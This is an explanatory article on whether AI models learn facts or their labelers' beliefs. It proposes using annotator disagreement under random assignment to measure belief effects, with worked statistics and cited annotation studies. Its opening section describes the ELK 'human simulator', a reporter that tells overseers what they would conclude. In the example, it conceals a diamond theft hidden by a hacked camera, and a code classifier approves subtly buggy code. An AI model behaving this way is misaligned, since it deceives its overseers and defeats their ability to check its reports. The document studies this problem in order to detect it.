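# Annotator disagreement and random assignment as a way to isolate the effect of labelers' beliefs

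## Why is it hard to tell a truthful answer from one that follows the labelers' beliefs?

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same item differently. The item may be a factual claim, a question with a proposed answer, or a pair of chatbot responses, and the people who label it are called annotators, labelers or raters. AI developers collect many of these labels because a person can often judge an answer that no programmer could specify in advance. A model then learns to give answers that fit the labels. Developers commonly treat disagreement as noise and settle it by majority vote. But disagreement may also help show whether a model has learned to report facts or to report what its labelers believe, which ordinary labels leave unclear.

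Truthful answers are hard to tell from answers that follow the labelers' beliefs because labelers are usually right. A label records what a person believes about an item. When that belief is correct, a model that reports facts and a model that reports labelers' beliefs give the same answer, and both fit the label. The two models give different answers only on items that labelers get wrong, which are also the items where a model with better information would be most useful.

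### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and motors. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the camera will show, and the system carries out plans whose forecast videos look good to people. A plan can look good on camera and still lose the diamond, because it may leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the doctored video, its internal computation must account for the tampering somewhere. The paper therefore considers adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope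 that it will answer honestly in complicated cases too.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would conclude, and gives that as its answer. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault example, compares the two reporters in a pair of worlds that look identical on camera. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it but a hacked camera hides the theft. When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

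No such pair of worlds occurs in the training set, since people chose the training cases for being easy to judge. The human simulator and the direct translator therefore incur the same loss (the numerical penalty for wrong answers), and the labels give no reason to expect one rather than the other. Labeling errors favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and avoids the penalty, while the direct translator contradicts them and is penalized. Christiano and colleagues write that if an honest reporter takes only 10,000 examples to learn, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They nonetheless set labeling errors aside, because they see several promising ways to remove or tolerate them, and treat the equal loss under perfect labels as the more fundamental obstacle.

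In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both halves of the argument. They call a model that predicts the grader's verdict an "evaluation simulator", because the grader need not be a person. Their example is a model that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label in training is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, and it will then approve code with a bug too subtle for her to notice. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it is optimal for its training objective under any shift in its environment. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that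 doesn't favor any of these agents over the others may still produce the simulator. This second result shows that the problem can occur but not how often, and actual models are not optimal under every shift. Still, it shows that correct labels are not enough to rule out a simulator. Other attempts to favor the direct translator have had little success so far. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its contest and had a counterexample for each main family of them.

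### Notation and the causal graph

In the vault example, it is easy to confuse the diamond, the picture of the diamond, and what someone concludes from the picture. The following symbols distinguish these three things for any item *i* and annotator *j*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a theft behind a hacked camera |
|---|---|---|
| W(i) | World state: the fact that the item is about | The diamond is gone |
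| E(i) | Evidence: what the annotator sees | A video with a diamond in it |
| B(i, j) | Belief: the probability the annotator gives to the item's claim | 0.95 that the diamond is there |
| L(i, j) | Label: the answer the annotator records | "Yes" |
| M(i) | The trained model's answer | "Yes" from a human simulator, "no" from a direct translator |

In a causal graph, an arrow from one such quantity to another means that a change in the first can cause a change in the second. Here an arrow runs from the world state to the evidence. This connection is imperfect, and a hacked camera breaks it completely.

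Both the evidence and the annotator affect belief, because two people can watch the same video and draw different conclusions. Lang and Forré (2025) model this step formally in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, an evaluator receives an observation, forms a belief about what the AI system did, and gives feedback based on that belief. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had the ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behavior. Beliefs can also be wrong when all the evidence is available. A person may see every line of an attempted proof but lack the competence to judge whether it is correct.

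The annotator's belief has an arrow to the label, as do her other traits (her care, strictness and values). In Lang and Forré's model, the evaluator's score is a sum over features of the behavior, where each term is the degree to which she believes a feature is present multiplied by how much she likes it. Two people with the same belief can therefore give different scores. The labels have an arrow to the trained model's answer, through training. The world state also has a route to the answer that bypasses the labelers, because the trained model gets its own information about the item from its input or from what it learned earlier.

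The graph deliberately has no arrow from belief or the choice of annotator to the world state, W, because neither can move the diamond. This restricts the graph to items with a fact behind them. If an item asks which of two poems an annotator likes better, there may be no W apart from her preference. The graph is a set of assumptions. Lang and Forré formalize the part from evidence to feedback, for a single evaluator, and the rest is a construction that later evidence has to support.

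### Why a correlation proves little

A natural first check is to ask annotators what they believe and see whether the model's answers match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators judge 1,000 claims, half of them true, and get 20 wrong, while the direct translator is always right.

| Claims | Number | "True" from the direct translator | "True" from the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
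| True, and annotators believe them | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| False, and annotators disbelieve them | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| True, but annotators disbelieve them | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| False, but annotators believe them | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The direct translator doesn't base its answers on what annotators believe. Yet it answers "true" to 490 of the 500 claims that annotators believe and to only 10 of the 500 that they disbelieve, so its answers have a correlation of 0.96 with their beliefs. The human simulator's correlation is 1. The two models differ only on the 20 claims that annotators get wrong. They give the same answers to the other 980, and adding more claims that annotators judge correctly would not help tell them apart.

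So only the 20 claims that annotators get wrong can distinguish a truthful answer from one that follows their beliefs, and a developer cannot easily find those claims. She would need to know W from a source other than the labels, and she collects labels because she has no such source. Even if she knew W, the comparison would be unreliable, because people make mistakes where the evidence is misleading rather than at random. A doctored photograph, for example, may fool the annotators and the model independently, and the model will then give the same wrong answer as the annotators without having copied them.

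Observational data record belief and answer as they happen to occur together, whereas interventional data record the answer after somebody sets the belief from outside. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the usual definition of intervening on a variable as fixing its value externally, which removes the influence of everything that normally causes it. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable. The observational quantity, P(M | B = b), is the distribution of the model's answers among items where belief happens to be b. The interventional quantity, P(M | do(B = b)), is the distribution if someone made the belief b regardless of the facts. In the table, the direct translator's answers shift by 96 percentage points with observed belief but would not shift at all under an intervention on it.

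Who labels which items can also distort observational data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that in many datasets the users who write the prompts also score the responses. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Their expertise affects both the items they see and the labels they give, so a model trained on their scores may learn that jargon appeals to everyone when it appeals only to experts. Assigning prompts at random removes the link between labelers and the items they see, but labelers still influence the labels. This is an advantage here because that influence is the effect to be isolated.

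### Counterfactual invariance to belief

The property to test for is a special case of counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) defined for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They had in mind checks such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and seeing whether a program changes its estimate of the reviewer's sentiment. Let Z be something that ought to make no difference, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z been z, with all else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except in cases of probability zero.

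The labelers' belief can take the place of Z. Let M(i; w, b) be the model's answer to item i when the world state is w and the labelers' belief is b. The model is counterfactually invariant to the labelers' belief if M(i; w, b) = M(i; w, b′) for all b and b′. Where the two answers differ, the difference is the belief effect on that item. This step is derived from the work of Veitch and colleagues, who do not discuss labelers' beliefs. The later papers that apply their idea to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses, do not discuss them either. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses features such as the length of a response, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses length and style.

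Unlike length, which is a property of the text the model reads, a labeler's belief usually appears nowhere in that text. It affects the model earlier, through the training labels. "Had the labelers believed otherwise" can therefore mean two things. A researcher could change the labelers' beliefs before training, collect the resulting labels, retrain the model and compare the answers. Or she could keep the trained model and change what a labeler would believe about a new item. In the vault example, she would keep the diamond stolen and compare a working camera with a hacked one. The direct translator answers "no" in both cases, while the human simulator answers "no" with the working camera and "yes" with the hacked one. But hacking the camera also changes the model's own input, so a model that reports truthfully but is fooled by the hack would look like a simulator. Retraining avoids this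 problem because the item and the evidence can stay exactly the same.

An honest model must also do more than give answers that don't vary with labelers' beliefs. A model that answers "true" to every question meets that condition perfectly but is useless. Because it would pass a test of invariance, a pass would need to come with evidence that the model's answers respond to W. A failure would show that labelers' beliefs have some influence on the answer beyond that of the facts.

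Veitch and colleagues conclude that ordinary data do not permit a direct check of whether a predictor is invariant to Z, because nobody observes the same text with two values of Z. They instead derive a pattern of statistical independence that every invariant predictor must show under a given causal graph, but they note that a predictor can show the pattern without being invariant. For belief, the obvious pattern to check for would be that the model's answers are unrelated to what annotators believe among items with the same world state, W. This check fails in the doctored photograph example, where belief and answer are correlated among the false claims because both depend on the same misleading evidence, even if belief has no effect on the answer. A test must therefore at least hold W fixed, and it would be better to hold the evidence fixed too and have belief vary for reasons unrelated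 to W or the evidence.

Two annotators who give different labels to the same item come close to meeting these conditions. Whether the diamond is there is the same for both of them, and so is the evidence if they watched the same video. The comparison works even if nobody knows whether the diamond is there. Assigning items to annotators at random also prevents any annotator from systematically getting the easy items or the true ones. The proposal is that disagreement within items, under random assignment, supplies the variation in belief that ordinary labels lack. Researchers could use it first to measure how belief affects labels and then, by training a model on those labels, how it affects the model's answers. No published study appears to have carried out the whole design, from assignment to trained model. Random assignment also selects annotators rather than beliefs, and annotators differ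 in strictness, care and values too, so it remains to be shown how much of the difference between two labels is due to belief.

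## What does a disagreement about one item show when annotators are assigned at random?

When two annotators label the same item differently, the facts about the item cannot explain the difference, but a slip, such as a misread word, still can. This comparison does not depend on random assignment, which becomes important when annotators label different items or when only some items get a second label.

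Statisticians have a standard notation for such comparisons. *More power to you* (2023), a paper on using machine learning to help people score texts in randomized trials, gives each student two potential texts, one she would write with the treatment and one without it. Both are fixed, and random assignment determines which one the researchers see. To apply the same notation to labels, let L(i, a) be the label annotator a would give item i, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Each item has one potential label for every annotator in the pool, and a researcher sees only the labels of the annotators who receive the item. The annotator effect of replacing a′ with a is L(i, a) − L(i, a′). This notation assumes that an annotator's label doesn't depend on who else has the item or what they said about it, so annotators must not confer.

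Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 claims. Sixty are true, 20 are plainly false, and 20 repeat a popular misconception that Ana believes but Ben doesn't.

| Claims | Number | "True" from Ana | "True" from Ben | Annotator effect on each claim (Ana minus Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Plainly false | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misconception | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.20 on average |

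Ana and Ben would give the same label to 80 of the claims. On the other 20, replacing Ben with Ana changes the label from "false" to "true". The average effect is therefore 0.20, although the effect on each claim is either 0 or 1.

### Fixing the facts and balancing the items

When two annotators label the same item, the shared item holds the world state fixed, not the random assignment. Suppose one of the 20 claims is that people use only a tenth of their brains. If Ana and Ben both label it, its truth is the same for both of them, however they were assigned to it. If Ana labels that claim and Ben labels one about the boiling point of water, they are judging different facts, even if the claims were assigned at random.

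Random assignment makes the two annotators' sets of claims comparable, so differences in the facts average out over many claims. Any two particular claims can still differ in their facts.

### Four ways to hand out the items

What a researcher can learn about the annotator effect depends on how many labels each item gets and who decides which annotator gives them.

| Design | What the labels identify | Result for Ana and Ben |
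|---|---|---|
| One label per item, assignment not random | Nothing without further assumptions | A gap of any size, possibly in the wrong direction |
| One label per item, random assignment | The average annotator effect | About 0.20 |
| Several labels on overlapping items | The effect on each shared item | The shared claims on which they differ |
| Every annotator on every item | The effect on every item | All 20 misconception claims |

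Suppose a manager using the first design gives Ben 50 true claims from an encyclopedia and gives Ana the remaining 50 claims. Ben labels all of his "true". Ana's set contains ten true claims, 20 plainly false ones and the 20 misconceptions, and she labels 30 of them "true". Ana now looks more skeptical than Ben, with a rate of 0.60 against 1.00, even though she would accept every claim that he would. The same misleading difference can appear when annotators choose their own claims.

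Survey researchers face this problem when they compare interviewers, because each interviewer's respondents may differ from the start. They call a design "interpenetrated" if it assigns respondents to interviewers at random. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (2024) adds respondents' characteristics to the model to check whether apparent differences between interviewers are spurious because the design lacks random assignment. This adjustment can correct only for recorded characteristics.

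With random assignment and 50 claims each, Ana will label about 40 of hers "true" and Ben about 30 of his. For these 100 claims, the standard error of the gap between their rates of "true" labels is 0.08, so the gap falls between 0.12 and 0.28 in roughly two-thirds of random splits. With one label per claim, a larger set of claims would make the estimate of the average gap more precise, but it could not show how many claims the two disagree on. Rates of 80% and 60% fit the table above, where they differ on 20 claims, but also fit a case in which Ana alone accepts 40 claims and Ben alone accepts another 20, so that they differ on 60.

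The range can be very wide with real annotators. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The rates of 66.7% and 30.0% alone imply only that those two annotators would disagree on between 37% and 97% of items. Because the annotators had items in common, the researchers could measure agreement directly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the new annotator's agreement with the two experienced annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11.

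*Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) similarly distinguishes average from individual effects, in an experiment that varied what annotators saw. In one version, annotators were randomly assigned to judge an item from one kind of input or another, which gave the average effect of each input on the label. In a second version, the same annotator labeled the item from one input, then received the other input as well and reported whether her answer changed, which gave the effect for that particular person. The design discussed here instead holds the input constant and changes the annotator.

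In the third design, Ana and Ben might label 60 claims each, with 20 in common, so that together they still cover all 100. If the researcher picks the shared claims at random, about four of them will repeat the misconception. She will see about four disagreements, with Ana choosing "true" each time, and can estimate that the two would differ on a fifth of the whole set. She won't know which of the other 80 claims they would disagree on. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used an incomplete assignment of this kind for ratings of paired responses and calculated correlations only between annotators who shared items. The correlations were 0.69 for form, 0.47 overall and 0.45 for meaning.

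Overlap can also make it possible to compare people who never label the same claim. If Ana shares claims with Ben, and Ben shares others with Carla, Ana's average difference from Carla is Ana's average difference from Ben plus Ben's from Carla. This works if each shared set is a random sample of the claims. It can fail badly if a manager sends only the difficult claims for a second opinion, because people will disagree more often on those claims than on the rest.

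When every annotator labels every item, their sets of items are identical, so random assignment has no differences to remove. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges each chose sentences for the same 16 cases. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label the same 500 items for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With this design, we can see exactly which 20 claims Ana and Ben disagree on, but not which of them is right.

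Randomization is still useful in the fourth design for setting the order of the items. *Intraclass correlation*, a paper on the statistics of agreement, separates the biases of raters from biases that come from the measuring procedure, such as learning or fatigue. Its linear model adds the two together. If Ana always reached the misconception claims when fresh and Ben always reached them when tired, the difference between their labels would include the effect of fatigue. Shuffling the claims separately for each annotator prevents this.

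### The components of a label

A label can be broken down into the parts that these designs separate or leave mixed together. If t is the occasion on which annotator a labels item i, then

L(i, a, t) = mean + item(i) + annotator(a) + annotator-by-item(i, a) + occasion(i, a, t).

The item component is how far labels on this item differ from the overall mean, regardless of who gives them. The annotator component is a person's general tendency to say "true" more or less often than others. The annotator-by-item component is specific to this person on this item and would recur if she labeled it again. The occasion component is whatever would not recur, such as a slip or a lapse of attention.

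Ana and Ben's 200 labels have a mean of 0.70. If neither makes slips, the annotator component is +0.10 for Ana and −0.10 for Ben, and the other components are as follows.

| Claims | Item | Annotator-by-item, Ana | Annotator-by-item, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Plainly false | −0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Misconception | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.40 |

Ana's label on a misconception claim is thus 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1. Subtracting Ben's label on the same claim cancels the mean and the item component, which is the advantage of using a shared item. The difference that remains is 0.20 from the annotator component plus 0.80 from the annotator-by-item component. On the other 80 claims, these contributions are 0.20 and −0.20, which cancel.

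The variance of all 200 labels is 0.21, of which the item component contributes 0.16, the annotator component 0.01 and the annotator-by-item component 0.04. Ana's misconception therefore accounts for all the disagreement, but only a fifth of the variance it causes appears in her overall rate of saying "true". The rest is in the annotator-by-item component, which single labels can't isolate. *Who and What?* (2026), which relates labels to features of texts and characteristics of annotators, similarly concludes that much of the variation may come from individual differences on certain items rather than from annotator characteristics or items alone.

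The same division appears in research on professional judgment. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) study unwanted variation in decisions, such as when two judges in one courthouse give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains that, in their scheme, total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, as when one cancer doctor always marks out larger areas for radiation than another. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how they handle particular cases, including occasion noise from passing causes such as fatigue. Level noise corresponds to the annotator component here, while pattern noise combines the annotator-by-item and occasion components. For Ana and Ben, level noise squared is 0.01 and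 pattern noise squared is 0.04.

### Telling a stable difference from a slip

If Ana and Ben each label a claim once, a researcher can't tell whether Ana believes it or clicked the wrong button. The same problem arises in any design with one observation per combination. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyzes 14,400 automated essay scores, one for each combination of person, task and two parts of the scoring system. It has to treat the four-way interaction as a residual because the data can't separate it from pure error. The researcher needs the same person to label the same item again, and adding more annotators or items would not help.

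Repeat labels help identify slips because an annotator who slips should contradict herself as well as her colleagues. Let p be the probability that Ana labels a given claim "true" each time she sees it, and let q be the same probability for Ben. If occasions are independent, Ana and Ben disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Ana contradicts her own earlier label with probability 2p(1 − p), and Ben contradicts his with probability 2q(1 − q). The rate at which they disagree with each other minus the average rate at which they contradict themselves equals (p − q)².

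Suppose Ana and Ben are both guessing, so p and q are 0.5. They disagree half the time, but each also contradicts themselves half the time, so the remainder is zero. If instead Ana says "true" with probability 0.95 and Ben with probability 0.05, they disagree 90.5% of the time and contradict themselves only 9.5% of the time. The remainder is 0.81, the square of the 0.90 gap between them.

People contradict themselves often enough for this correction to matter. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's label 66.7% of the time. On the offensive-language task, which had only two possible labels, they disagreed with each other 31.7% of the time and with themselves 25.6% of the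 time. By the formula above, this gap of 6.1 points means that two workers' probabilities of calling an item offensive typically differ by about 25 percentage points. That difference is real, but counting every disagreement as stable would greatly overstate it. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others was widest in natural language inference, where workers matched themselves 72.6% of the time and each other 58.6% of the time.

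These figures probably overstate inconsistency on ordinary items, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. These ratings look steadier, but the contrast is smaller than it seems, because an average change of 0.25 points would result if annotators changed a quarter of their ratings by one point.

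Researchers in this field seldom collect repeat labels. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough information to determine the time between the two labels. The interval matters because an annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which hides slips, and one who has since learned something may sincerely change her mind.

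An annotator who gives an item a different label the second time may have changed their mind rather than slipped. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then did it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different names. The changes followed a pattern, with much the same sequence of functions starting one step apart. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated better with each other (0.68) than either annotator's new scores did with her own old ones. Independent slips at a constant rate would not produce that result. Either both annotators worked more carefully the second time or their standards had moved closer together. The assumption that occasions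 are independent can therefore fail, and the occasion component then includes changes of mind as well as slips.

A disagreement about one item can shrink when annotators review their labels, as happened in the second round of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study. At least a month after labeling, the same four annotators read all the labels and their one-sentence explanations, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. One item asked whether newspaper inserts "can cost as much as $5", given that their price might be as low as five or six cents. Two annotators had answered that the text leaves this open, one that it follows, and one that it contradicts the text. In the second round, the annotators who had said "follows" and "contradicts" both rejected their own explanations, so only the first answer was still upheld by anyone who had given it. Over the whole dataset, annotators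 upheld 88.57% of their own labels and explanations, and 37.6% of items had at least one label that they withdrew as an error. However, they could also read their colleagues' reasons, so some may have been persuaded rather than have noticed a slip. Having them label the items again without seeing anyone's reasons would avoid this problem.

We can't explain a difference just by knowing that it is stable. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five sources of problems with labels (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and warn that they can look alike in the finished labels. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to tell subjective items from ambiguous ones. If people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, that would indicate a subjective item, and if they disagreed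 with both, an ambiguous one. But when two researchers classified the items by hand, their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement rates, and the researchers agreed poorly with each other.

Similar items can sometimes stand in for repeat labels. If a researcher knows beforehand which 20 claims repeat the misconception, and Ana labels all 20 "true", slips are not a plausible explanation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tests for consistency across items by shuffling annotators' names among the responses to each item 5,000 times. This keeps the items and responses the same but breaks any link between a person and a habit. In the VariErr data, habits in how annotators wrote their explanations had an average effect size of 0.039, compared with 0.006 after shuffling. Because the method detects tendencies that recur across items, it would miss a false belief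 that affected only one claim. The researcher would still need a second label from the same person for that claim.

### A statistical framework for human labeling

Chew, Eckman and colleagues make the fullest attempt to estimate such components for annotators in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). They model a label as a true value plus an error, and divide the error into the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. In their example of a stable error, an annotator without medical knowledge twice labels a true claim about vitamin D "false". In their example of noise, the same annotator first accepts the true claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the second time. For tasks where several readings are defensible, they add a term for how a particular annotator interprets a particular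 item, which is close to the annotator-by-item component above.

Several models fitted to the VariErr data each predict a yes-or-no outcome on a logistic scale. On this scale, a variance measures how much the odds of that outcome differ between items or between people.

| Outcome | Estimated variances |
|---|---|
| The label is an error by the standard of the consensus | Item 0.55, annotator 0.09, trial 0.05 |
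| The annotator later rejects her own explanation | Annotator 1.41, item close to 0 |
| One annotator accepts another's label and explanation | Judging annotator 1.16, item 0.94, pairing of the two annotators 0.23, labeling annotator 0.02 |

In the first model, items account for 80% of the three estimated variances, annotators for 13% and trials for 7%. These shares leave out the chance variation in individual answers, which a logistic model assumes has a variance of about 3.29. With it included, items account for about 14% and annotators for about 2%. In the third model, the judging annotator accounts for about half of the estimated variance and the item for 40%. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect stable differences between people more than a shared difficulty with certain items.

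The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the variances suggests. All the variances between people come from four annotators. The second and third models measure how readily an annotator accepts an explanation, not how she would label the item. The two "trials" in the first model are two ways of scoring one original label, first by whether it matches the consensus, and then with an adjustment for whether the annotator later found her own explanation sensible. Because no one labeled an item again, the variance of 0.05 can't serve as an estimate of slips. None of the models includes the theory's annotator-by-item term, which would contain most of the effect of Ana's misconception. The pairing term in the third model shows that some pairs of annotators accept each other's reasoning more than other pairs do, averaged over all items.

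Chew and colleagues warn that a sparse design, with few annotators, few repeats or little overlap in items, can confound the components, and that some estimates may then fall at the edge of their possible range, such as a variance of zero. They recommend more annotators, items that the annotators share, and repeated labels over time. For Ana and Ben, full overlap and repetition would mean that both label all 100 claims twice, which takes 400 labels instead of 100. Repeating only a random sample of the claims would take fewer labels and show how stable the two annotators are on average, but not whether Ana would give the same label again to any claim outside the sample.

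## Is the difference between two annotators a difference in belief?

Random assignment lets a researcher compare two annotators fairly, but it can't separate the effect of their beliefs from the effects of their other differences. If Ana labels a claim instead of Ben, the label may change because they differ in beliefs, values, caution, effort, skill or reading of the guidelines. This is the main objection to treating disagreement under random assignment as a measure of belief.

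Suppose two other annotators, Dana and Eli, both give a claim a probability of 0.6. Dana answers "true" whenever she thinks a claim is more likely true than false, so her threshold is 0.5. Eli wants to be surer and answers "true" only above 0.7. Dana therefore records "true" and Eli records "false", although they believe exactly the same thing. If t(a) is the threshold of annotator a, both of them follow the rule

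L(i, a) = 1 if B(i, a) > t(a), and 0 otherwise.

Neither threshold is a mistake. Suppose an annotator thinks that accepting a false claim is c times as bad as rejecting a true one. Answering "true" then has an expected loss of c(1 − B) and answering "false" has an expected loss of B, so she should answer "true" only if B is greater than c/(1 + c). Dana's threshold fits c = 1. Eli's fits c = 7/3, so he thinks accepting a false claim is a little more than twice as bad as rejecting a true one. They disagree about how bad each kind of error is, which is a matter of values.

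Collecting more labels would not reveal whether two annotators differ in their beliefs or in how probable a claim must be before they label it "true". Dana might require a probability of 0.5 and Eli 0.7. If they have identical beliefs about 100 claims, and 15 of the probabilities lie between 0.5 and 0.7, Dana will label 15 more claims "true" than Eli does, which is an average annotator effect of 0.15. They would disagree about the same 15 claims if they labeled them again, so correcting for slips would not remove any of the disagreements. Labels can also hide a difference in belief. If Dana gives a claim a probability of 0.55 and Eli gives it 0.95, both label it "true".

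When annotators differ in both beliefs and thresholds, there may be no single answer to how much of their disagreement is due to belief. Suppose Dana gives a claim a probability of 0.65 and records "true", while Eli gives it 0.40 and records "false". If Dana had Eli's belief, she would switch to "false", which suggests that belief explains the whole disagreement. But if Eli had Dana's belief, he would still record "false", because 0.65 is below his threshold, which suggests that belief explains none of it. Both calculations are correct, so a belief effect has to refer to a particular change in belief, and to either a particular annotator or an average over a particular group.

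Differences in skill mostly affect labels through belief, as when two radiologists see different things in the same X-ray. An annotator who hurries may form a worse belief, or she may have a good one and still click the default answer. Annotators may also interpret the guidelines differently, so that one labels a roughly right claim "true" and another does not.

### What predicts disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on disagreement in language processing, sorts the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include ambiguous wording and missing context. Task factors include unclear guidelines, screen design and the rating scale. Annotator factors include group identity, individual preferences and inconsistent behavior. Two people who label the same item on the same screen share the data and the task, so ambiguity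 or a vague guideline can make them disagree only if they resolve it differently. Xu and Jurgens note that factors can interact in this way. A false belief about the subject of an item would count as an annotator factor, but so would many other differences. For example, they cite research linking agreeableness and conscientiousness to more lenient ratings, and neither trait is a belief about the item.

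Effort can change labels without any new information about the item. In an experiment reported in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), annotators checked labels presented as the work of an AI system. They corrected fewer labels when marking an error also required them to enter the right value. An annotator who doubts a label may thus leave it because correcting it takes work, while a more patient annotator with the same doubts may change it. Beck also found that annotators became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or offensive as a task went on.

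Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, recruited 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom to relabel 1,600 online posts for sexism or misogyny, with up to 23 labels per post. The workers also completed three short questionnaires measuring right-wing authoritarianism, social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups), and hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to policies that aim to improve women's position. The researchers then regressed the labels on gender and the three scores, with a separate baseline for each annotator.

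| Annotator characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | 2.61 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| High social dominance | −1.71 | 0.69 | 0.039 |
| High neosexism | −1.54 | 0.60 | 0.039 |
| Male | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.073 |

A positive coefficient means that annotators with the characteristic were more likely to call a post sexist. If the coefficients are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no labels, the model predicts that a woman with moderate scores on all three scales will call a post sexist about 70% of the time. If her social dominance score is high instead, the prediction falls to about 30%. The effect of gender was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing several characteristics.

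These effects are large, but 43 people is a small sample to divide among so many categories. The standard errors are large, and the coefficient for very high authoritarianism was only 0.73 and not significant, which is odd if authoritarianism influences the labels. Agreement among the workers was barely above chance, at 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even if the coefficients are right, they don't show whether attitudes change labels through belief. Someone with a high neosexism score may not recognize a post as demeaning to women, or may recognize it and not think it bad enough to count. The neosexism scale can't distinguish these cases because it covers both a factual belief, that feminist changes put men at an unfair disadvantage, and hostility to women's demands.

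Political attitudes had much less effect in a task that asked what a sentence said. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments that asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to identify a party's position from a single sentence. Half the sentences stated a position (the Democrats want a wealth tax for the richest Americans), and the others were vague (the Democrats want a different tax system). The researchers randomized which kind of sentence a respondent saw and whether it named the party or called it "X". They preregistered the Dutch experiment but not the American one.

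Respondents almost always identified the position correctly when the sentence stated it. The distance between a respondent's politics and the party's had practically no overall effect on accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.002 in the Netherlands. The results for vague sentences were mixed. Political distance made a difference of about ten percentage points in the Netherlands under a strict scoring rule that accepted only "no stance", and about five points in the United States under a looser rule that the researchers added later. Respondents who knew more about politics were more likely to match the researchers' answer key in the Netherlands but less likely to match it in the United States.

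The vague sentences show how a true belief can lead to a label that is wrong according to the answer key. A Dutch respondent who knows that the GreenLeft party wants lower nitrogen emissions may answer "in favor" when she reads that GreenLeft wants a different nitrogen policy. A respondent who reads the sentence literally answers "no stance". He may know just as much about GreenLeft, in which case the two differ only in how they understand the task.

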